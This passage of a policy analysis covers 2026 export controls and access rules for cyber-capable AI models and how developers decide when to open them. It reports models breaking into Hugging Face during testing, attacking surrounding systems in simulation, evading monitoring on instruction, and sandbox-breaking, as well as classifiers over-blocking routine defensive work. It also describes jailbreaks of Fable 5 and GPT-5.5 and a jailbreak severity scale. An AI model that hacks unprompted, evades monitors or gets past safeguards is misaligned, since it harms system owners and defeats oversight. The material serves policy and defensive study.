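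The members controlled the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself because they knew that security researchers also write exploits. In May 2015, BIS proposed a US version of the controls that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada.

Researchers and companies submitted more than 260 comments, many of which explained how the rule would obstruct defensive work. To show that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often has to explain how to exploit it. That explanation might have counted as controlled technology, so the researcher might have needed a licence to report the flaw to a foreign software maker. Under the deemed-export rule, a security company might also have needed a licence to let an American and a foreign employee in the same office work on the flaw together.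 Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

BIS dropped the draft, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to change the text they had agreed on. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who has criticised the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, took part in the negotiations. In December 2017, the members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to cyber incidents.

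The 2015 draft did little damage because BIS published it before it took effect, and the people it would have harmed had two months to explain the problem. Nobody outside the government had that chance with the June order. A real emergency may not leave two months for comments, but the government can still publish a rule when it has to act quickly. The November rule on chips took effect as soon as BIS published it, and the public then had 60 days to comment.

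### The exception for cybersecurity exports

BIS eventually put the Wassenaar controls into US law together with an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which has been in force since March 2022. The exception lets companies send the controlled tools and technology to most of the world without applying for a licence.

Whether ACE covers an export depends on the country, user and purpose. It does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and it excludes most government users in countries of concern. For private users in the countries that worry the United States most, including China and Russia, it is much narrower but still allows exports to banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, as well as exports for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. It also covers most deemed exports to private individuals. Exporters may not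 use it if they know or have reason to know that the recipient will attack a system without its owner's permission.

ACE was not designed for AI models, and it is unclear how far the underlying controls apply to them. The controls cover software "specially designed" to create or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose model like Fable 5 probably does not meet that definition, though a model trained to write exploits, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, comes closer. Even if the controls covered a model, using it remotely might not count as an export.

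Its structure is still a better guide than the June order. If Commerce had followed it, Anthropic's foreign researchers could have kept working on the safeguards, and the order would not have treated a Canadian developer the same as a Russian intelligence officer.

### What a better rule would contain

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above a published technical threshold in a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Every developer would then know in advance what worries the government. The threshold should depend on what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, since blocking a model that finds only what GPT-5.5 can find protects nobody. Congress would also need to decide whether using a hosted model counts as an export, which a published threshold would not settle.

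| Question | The order of 12 June | A better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Two named models from one company | Any model above a published threshold |
| Which users? | Every foreign person | Named governments, companies and countries of concern |
| Which exemptions? | None until 26 June | Vetted defenders and the developer's own staff |
| What evidence? | None in writing, according to Anthropic | A written technical finding that the developer can answer |
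| Who reviews it? | No formal review by other departments | Other departments within days, then a court |
| When does it end? | When Commerce is satisfied | On a fixed date, unless officials renew it with reasons |

Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, because a full description of a jailbreak would help people use it. The developer and a judge could still see that evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the order. He argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

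The rule should also avoid using nationality to decide who can use a public model. To enforce a nationality limit, a developer would have to check the passports of hundreds of millions of users, and a foreign agency could still use a stolen American account. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has already changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data. Nationality checks are more practical in a programme like Project Glasswing or Daybreak, where the developer already knows its customers and can ask them who will use the model. Even there, a person's employer and purpose are usually better guides to the risk than their nationality.

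## Extending access to allied and other countries

Hospitals in Lyon, Nairobi and Boston may run the same operating system, browser and encryption library, so one flaw can expose all three to the same attackers. But in 2026 the companies with the best tools for finding such flaws are American, and a foreign hospital can use those tools only if both the companies and the US government allow it.

The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access to Mythos in April, after hearing that it had found flaws in systems their banks and governments used every day. No European institution could see the findings.

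Hospitals in a country without access still get the fixes to shared software. The country mainly loses the chance to look for flaws in software that only it uses, such as its tax system, and to judge for itself how dangerous the model is.

### The European Union's five-month wait

In mid-April, Politico asked eight European national cyber agencies about Mythos. Only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). On 17 April, the European Commission confirmed that it was also talking to the company. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, noted that Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Landauro, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). In his reading, the code obliges a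 company to assess risks even from a service it may not offer in Europe.

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer the EU access to a model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts this offer with Anthropic's position. Anthropic had just declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times by then and still had no access to Mythos.

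Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May and returned with an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 1 June, an ENISA spokesperson said that "the conditions are still being agreed" (Dubois and Murgia 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). One open question was how much Anthropic would be able to see of the EU's own systems. This was a reasonable worry, because requests to such a model can reveal unfixed flaws in government networks, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data that an American company controls, even if it stores the data abroad. The EU also first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

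The US export order of 12 June stopped all foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how the Commission then had to negotiate with the White House as well as with Anthropic. That article and others say that ENISA lost its access, but the agency had none at the start of June, so it more likely lost an offer of access. Euronews (2026) wrote in early July that ENISA had restricted access, which is hard to reconcile with what the Commission said later.

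On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

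The export order explains only part of the delay, since it was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the confirmation. Techzine adds that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations after the order ended, so US policy may have delayed access for longer than those 18 days. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) also describes months of hard negotiation over how much ENISA could use the model.

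The delay used up most of the head start that Mythos could have given ENISA in looking for flaws in Europe's own systems. By 10 September, anyone, including attackers, could download GLM-5.3, a comparable tool.

### Britain and other allies

Britain had a much better start because its testing body, AISI, evaluated Mythos Preview before the April launch, under one of several evaluation agreements it has with AI companies. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. But AISI had the model for testing, which can help ministers anticipate dangers but does not repair systems such as hospital networks.

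These agreements did not protect Britain from the export order. Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by early August. In September, however, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations did get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get either company's next models.

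British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. Anthropic has not explained its decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come" and thinks a British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years is not serious. The evidence for such a trend is mixed, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. But Anthropic's decision does show that developers can refuse under the evaluation agreements.

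Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, a developer that stops working with AISI loses one of its best outside testers. Other countries would also lose test results, because AISI publishes many of its own and few governments could produce them. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make testing compulsory. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

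Less is public about other allies' access. On 1 June, Dubois and Murgia knew of no foreign government except Britain's that had used Mythos, so Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea had no confirmed access. Project Glasswing admitted foreign companies the next day, but a company's membership does not give its government access to the model.

Canada and Australia belong to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Japan and South Korea are not members. OpenAI briefed the alliance on a cyber product in the spring. In June, the alliance warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, according to *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). These briefings help a government prepare, but they do not let it search its own systems.

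### Four ways for a state to get access

| Basis | What it gives | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a company | Use of the model for defence or testing, on the company's terms | The company withdraws it, or the company's government orders it to |
| Agreement between governments | Potentially, advance notice of restrictions and exemptions for named defenders | Either government leaves the agreement |
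| Market law | Information, and access for evaluating the model's risks | The company leaves the market, or its own government forbids it to comply |
| A model the state runs itself | Any use, with no outsider watching | Nobody can withdraw the copy, but newer models and chips may become unavailable |

Most foreign access in 2026 has depended on agreements with companies. These can start quickly, and a company may even want to extend them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, said in April that he was excited for allied governments to use the technology to defend democracies under attack. But ENISA's case shows that such an agreement offers little assurance of access when the company's own government objects.

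The EU hopes to make companies' access decisions more predictable. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, says developers often do not reveal how they choose who gets access. The Commission promises a "blueprint" by the end of the year with an admission procedure and criteria, including security requirements, for different kinds of European organisations. Developers would give early notice of planned access programmes. The blueprint should also say what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. All of this is guidance, and The Record notes that the plan has no legal force.

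An agreement between governments could fix the main weakness of company access. The US government could, for example, promise to exempt named allied hospitals, response teams and testing bodies from any future order, or to give them several weeks' notice so they can finish urgent work. Britain, one of America's closest allies, got neither in June, and the secrecy of the US review framework leaves it unclear whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. The United States would give up some freedom to act in an emergency, but its allies would have less reason to build their security around non-US models.

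#### What the AI Act can compel

Of these allies, only the EU already has a law it can use. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models. It can ask a developer for information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. In May, Regnier said the Commission would use these powers to get access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP.

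Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, a developer that sells the public version in Europe would probably struggle to keep the restricted one out of an evaluation. This weakens an argument Anthropic might once have made, that the law did not cover a model it did not offer in Europe.

However, the law gives access to evaluators, who test a model, while defenders need to use it. The Commission could use the law to measure how well a model breaks into networks, but not to have the model scan a Spanish hospital's network for a year. The law's sanctions are also poorly suited to getting defenders access. Withdrawing a restricted model from the EU market would take it from the few European defenders who have it. A fine is a better threat because it depends on worldwide revenue, but a company could not comply with both US and EU law if the US forbade the access that the EU demanded.

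The Commission also lacks testers. It acknowledges that most leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU, and it plans to support a European one in 2027. Until then, the Commission may not be able to use its legal right fully.

### Whether to rely on American models

The export order made an old European complaint more general. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded to the loss of Mythos and Fable by saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, called it "another wake-up call". The research firm Gartner thought this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again.

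Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the embargo to those revelations. The Obama administration's reforms did not fully restore trust, and EU judges have since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry argues that the embargo again treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to treat the United States the same way. He also counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects.

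The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with security concerns that affect allies too. That may be true, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the volatility of American policy more than any single decision. Allies can plan for a strict rule much more easily than for one that changes within three weeks.

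Buying from two American companies would not solve Carney's problem, because both are subject to the same government, which also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. This is the best argument for sovereign AI, models that a country controls itself. French leaders called for more support for Mistral, the leading European developer, and the Commission is backing an open-source model that will work in all 24 EU languages.

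Building competitive models in Europe would be difficult because of the cost, which the European Commission estimates at hundreds of billions of euros. The Commission is spending about €200 million on AI security research under its current budget. It says that failing to build the models could cost even more, but doesn't estimate how much. Researchers at the University of Surrey consider it nearly impossible for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China, and propose more modest ways to keep some freedom of action.

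A country that needs a backup only for cyber defence has a much cheaper option. It can keep a good open-weight model running on its own computers, train its security teams to use it, and switch to it when a foreign model becomes unavailable. The Commission already recommends using available open models to find flaws, and wants to offer public computing power for this. Such a model would be some months behind the best, which is tolerable in a backup.

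### Excluding China

The case for keeping Chinese organisations away from a model like Mythos is strong. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. A Chinese company that used Mythos to find a flaw in its routers would have to tell its government, probably before it had a fix, and state hackers could use the flaw against those routers abroad. The distillation campaigns that US agencies attribute to Chinese companies are another reason.

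Withholding information about individual flaws from Chinese software makers is harder to justify. Chinese hospitals run much of the same software as hospitals elsewhere, and attackers use poorly protected computers in any country to attack other countries. A developer can send a Chinese company a report about that company's own product without giving it the model. If the flaw is in shared code, the developer can wait to send the report until a fix is ready, as Microsoft now does.

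China officially regards such exclusion as illegitimate. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. The initiative predates Mythos, but its objection fits a programme whose members an American company selects. China's own rules weaken its complaint, because they prohibit sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

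Chinese companies have responded more effectively by publishing strong models that anyone can download. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that these will be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, with relatively little risk. A ministry that runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers does not have to show its requests to Anthropic or Z.ai, and neither company can switch the model off.

If exclusion pushes foreign defenders towards these models, the United States loses customers and influence. Attackers gain little, since they can download the models whether or not a ministry uses them. A ministry that uses them does take on a new dependence, because Z.ai could keep its next model private. It would also struggle to tell whether a model had learned to overlook certain flaws, though it could compare the model's results with those of one from another country.

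### Countries with little to bargain with

The EU has about 450 million people, a law with large fines and direct contact with the White House, yet it waited five months for access. A small or poor country has none of these advantages and often has weaker defences. In 2022, a ransomware gang crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the president declared a national emergency. Weeks later, another attack took the public health service's computers offline.

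Choosing partners by how many people depend on their code is defensible even for a poor country. Its hospitals gain more when Microsoft fixes Windows than when the country's ministry gets access to a model it has no staff to use. But the hospitals benefit only if someone installs the fix before attackers use it to work out the flaw.

Early access elsewhere can therefore leave a country worse off if it is slow to install fixes. Suppose software makers publish 100 urgent fixes a month and the country's hospitals install 20% of them in time, leaving 80 publicly known flaws unfixed. If AI raises the number of fixes to 250 and the hospitals still install 20%, they are left with 200. They would have to install 68% to get back to 80. The hospitals would have fewer secret flaws, which helps most against skilled attackers, but ordinary criminals mostly use known ones.

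A fair programme would help poorer countries repair their software before giving them a powerful model. A developer could pay for security staff in national response teams, the public bodies that handle cyberattacks, and tell those teams which fixes are most urgent. Many of these teams already work together through FIRST, an international association with members in more than 100 countries. The Commission's plan includes a related scheme that matches open-source projects with sponsors who provide skilled people or AI tools. The scheme is meant for Europe, but repairs to open-source code help everyone who installs them.

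Some countries also need to search their own software for flaws. A regional response team or a vetted testing firm could run the scans and share the results, so these countries, like Claude Security's customers, would not need direct access to the model. This would limit the risk of an official passing the model to the country's spies or to criminals. Officials would still see the flaws in their country's own systems, and a repressive government might use some of them against its citizens. The scanning team should therefore report flaws in widely used products directly to their makers and give the government only the findings about its own systems.

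Anthropic's credits for local governments go only to American ones. Extending them abroad would be a cheap first step, and a more useful one if part of the money paid people to install fixes. Developers could also reserve some places for regional response teams in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, so that these teams don't have to compete with the EU for attention. Giving accounts to a few regional teams would also add far less risk of a leak than giving one to every government.

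## Deciding when to open access to everyone

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later. It had expected rivals to need much longer than nine weeks to catch up. It could release Fable 5 that early because it withheld the most dangerous functions from the public. By December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had opened those functions to the public.

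### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | How to measure it | Main weakness | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are strong enough | How long experts need to find a serious jailbreak, and how many harmful and harmless requests the safeguards block | Nobody has agreed on a pass mark, and the seller usually decides | Anthropic for Fable 5, OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra |
| Defenders are prepared | Dangerous flaws fixed in essential software, and the time until users install the fixes | Defenders may never catch up | Neither company cited it for Fable 5 or Astra |
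| Rivals offer the same | Results of the same tasks on models that anyone can use | The least careful rival sets the date | Anthropic, for individual functions |
| A fixed date | The calendar | The date may arrive before the safeguards are ready | Z.ai, for GLM-5.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both based this decision mainly on whether their safeguards are good enough. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release Mythos-level capabilities to all its users once it could reliably prevent misuse, and in June it decided that its safeguards were sufficient. Under its formal *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Models at the next level, "Critical", also require safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board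 committee oversees them. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework which test result would stop a release.

Defenders' readiness is the criterion for opening access that best fits the purpose of a head start. Waiting for it would have kept Fable 5 off the market in June, when maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. But it could keep a model restricted forever, because each new model finds more flaws. A developer could avoid this by choosing a list of essential programs at the start and counting only the flaws in them that attackers could use to do serious damage.

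The third trigger works best when applied to one function at a time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. Anthropic applies this idea to finding vulnerabilities. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but sees a benefit in letting it find flaws that those models would catch. Anthropic can then loosen the restrictions as other models improve, without releasing everything because one competitor did.

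A fixed date for opening access prevents a developer from prolonging a restriction for commercial reasons, but it does not make the model safer. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and researchers at Anthropic then got past them in most attempts. A date is more useful as a review deadline, by which the developer must either open access or publish its reasons for waiting.

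OpenAI used another test for GPT-2 in 2019, when it released small versions and watched for misuse before publishing the largest. That was reasonable for a model that might write spam, but if a model can break into a power company, the first clear evidence of misuse could be a disaster.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, Project Glasswing's members could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much. Everyone else got Fable 5, the same model with classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

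Anthropic cited several tests as evidence that the safeguards were ready. Fable 5 made no progress on the company's cyber evaluations when they were run without trying to evade the classifiers. One outside partner sent the model harmful requests, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

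AISI got further, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that within hours AISI found a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

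These results support Anthropic's fairly modest claim that its safeguards make jailbreaks slow and expensive. They are weaker evidence about what a determined state could do. A thousand hours is what 25 people work in a week, and a public model can attract far more than 25 attackers on its first day.

### The safety margin

A classifier cannot determine why someone is asking a question, so Anthropic sets it to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. This buffer, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin", makes it harder for a harmful request to pass as an innocent one. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

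Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** building ransomware, sabotaging a water system and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, writing exploits and other professional work that imitates an attack. Anthropic expects to block this too, until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.
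- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic wants to allow most of this but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
- **Benign:** fixing known flaws, analysing malware or investigating an intrusion. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Widening the classifier's margin can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model receives 100,000 requests about security, and 100 of them are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 80 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 98 harmful requests and 15,000 harmless ones. The wider margin therefore blocks 18 more harmful requests and 14,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 800 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

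That could still be a good trade if one of the 18 would have led to a major attack, especially since blocked users get an answer from Opus 4.8. It is a poor trade if the 18 would only have produced information attackers can find elsewhere.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifier will often get answers only to harmless requests within the margin. Anthropic described the Amazon researchers' discovery as this kind of gap.

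### The Amazon report and the government's response

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Their report led to the June export order.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work.

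Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that security workers were already complaining that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive tasks. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier made the model somewhat less useful and barely improved safety, though it probably helped get the model back online.

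The government saw a larger danger. According to CyberScoop, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks would soon unlock Fable 5's serious hacking abilities. Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

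AISI's quick progress makes the officials' worry more credible than the Amazon report alone does. The new classifier targets one technique and does little to stop others, so it was a weak reason to lift the order if officials feared jailbreaks in general. If they feared only the technique in the report, Anthropic's comparison suggests they had little to fear. The best evidence for reopening was CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards as a whole, though that comes from Anthropic's account.

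### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in September OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. *Capability gain* is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. *Breadth* is the number of different attacks it helps with. *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn it into an attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain it. The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

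The table applies the draft to two invented cases.

| Criterion | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds an old flaw that free scanners already detect | Writes working exploits for unknown flaws in common operating systems |
| Capability gain | Zero | Highest score, because the results match an expert's |
| Breadth | Not scored; it works on one flaw | Highest score; it works on many kinds of target |
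| Ease of weaponization | Not scored; it takes many attempts | Highest score; one prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored; the prompt is on a public forum | Highest score; the prompt is on a public forum |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The mild case is rated informational even though anyone can copy the prompt, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. The Amazon jailbreak would probably be rated informational too, if Anthropic's comparison is right. If a trusted researcher had reported the severe jailbreak privately, it would score zero for discoverability, which would lower its total. The developer could then raise the level, for example if it had no quick fix, but under the rules it could never set the level below the one given by the total.

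A jailbreak's severity also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

The scale measures the risk from criminals better than the risk from intelligence agencies. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work gets low scores for ease and discoverability, but an agency can do the work and will keep the technique secret. Lutnick warned about this kind of user in his first letter. Developers can raise a score, and they will need to do so in such cases.

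CNAS proposes a similar scale that also accounts for whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This addition would be useful because an attack on a company's network takes many steps. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to reproduce each jailbreak and assess its severity. Outside scoring would be more convincing than a developer's own, but the NSA might want to keep a good jailbreak for itself, so CAISI would be the better choice to lead.

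### OpenAI's partial release of Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with Astra, which it thought might be Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not meet the company's stricter security rules.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself, as Astra does, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could build a complete attack on a protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

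Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI let the public use the model for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but blocked them from creating exploits with it. The few testers with full access included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Forlini reports that OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with these testers, and to admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue tier once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

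Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not the share of real attacks that would succeed, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for patterns of abuse. The 91.5% also cannot be compared with Anthropic's figure of over 99%, which covers a single known technique. OpenAI makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers risky. This acts as a safety margin that mainly affects those users instead of everyone, which is fairer to most users if OpenAI picks the right accounts.

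OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during testing in July. In a simulation based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, and warned that the extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade this kind of monitoring when instructed to. Before opening access to a model that can hack on its own, a developer should therefore test how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, as well as how well it resists jailbreaks.

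Both companies ended up with a restricted version and a public one, but they timed the releases differently. Anthropic gave defenders a restricted model first and opened a safer version nine weeks later, while OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks and then released the public and restricted versions almost together. OpenAI's approach avoids favouring a small group for months, but it gives defenders very little time with the new model before everyone else has it. The short head start matters less as long as the public version's safeguards work.

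### Practice by December 2026

Both companies have kept this arrangement for newer models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's public models in October blocked most cyber work. In November, Anthropic split its next model the same way, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The safety margin seems to be inconveniencing users less. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as its predecessor's. A classifier can block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because the developer has made the margin smaller, and only the second reduces safety. Independent testers could find out which happened by trying the same jailbreaks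 on both versions.

In November, OpenAI again put its strongest cyber capabilities in a separate restricted model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to be working towards unrestricted access for everyone. Anthropic requires better control over who uses penetration testing and exploit development before it unblocks them, which would lead to wider verified access. OpenAI has rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to a few organisations. Opening access to these capabilities probably means letting any qualified defender get them within days, so the speed and fairness of verification matter more than a public release date.

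### Whether public versions make restricted ones pointless

Public access to Fable 5.2 may make restricting Mythos 5.2 look pointless, because the two models share the same weights and only the safeguards keep Fable users from Mythos's hacking abilities. A universal jailbreak of Fable would undo much of the vetting of Mythos users, since attackers would no longer need to apply. Rivals can also train their own models on Fable's answers.

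The safeguards still greatly limit what people can get from the model if they have not bypassed them. In OpenAI's August test, the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber answered nearly all requests for advanced attack techniques, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol answered almost none. Defenders who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable therefore cannot rely on the public version.

The objection holds for everyday work. A team that writes secure code, analyses malware or investigates break-ins should be able to use a public model, and if it can't, the developer should fix the classifier before asking the team to get verified. The objection is also stronger against Anthropic's approach than against OpenAI's. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately to be better at finding unknown flaws, so someone who jailbroke the public model would still not get all of the restricted model's capabilities.

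Open-weight models can reduce the value of restricting access more than closed models can, because nobody can repair their safeguards once people have downloaded them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, has matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so developers should first unblock the cyber functions that open models already perform as well as Mythos 5 does.
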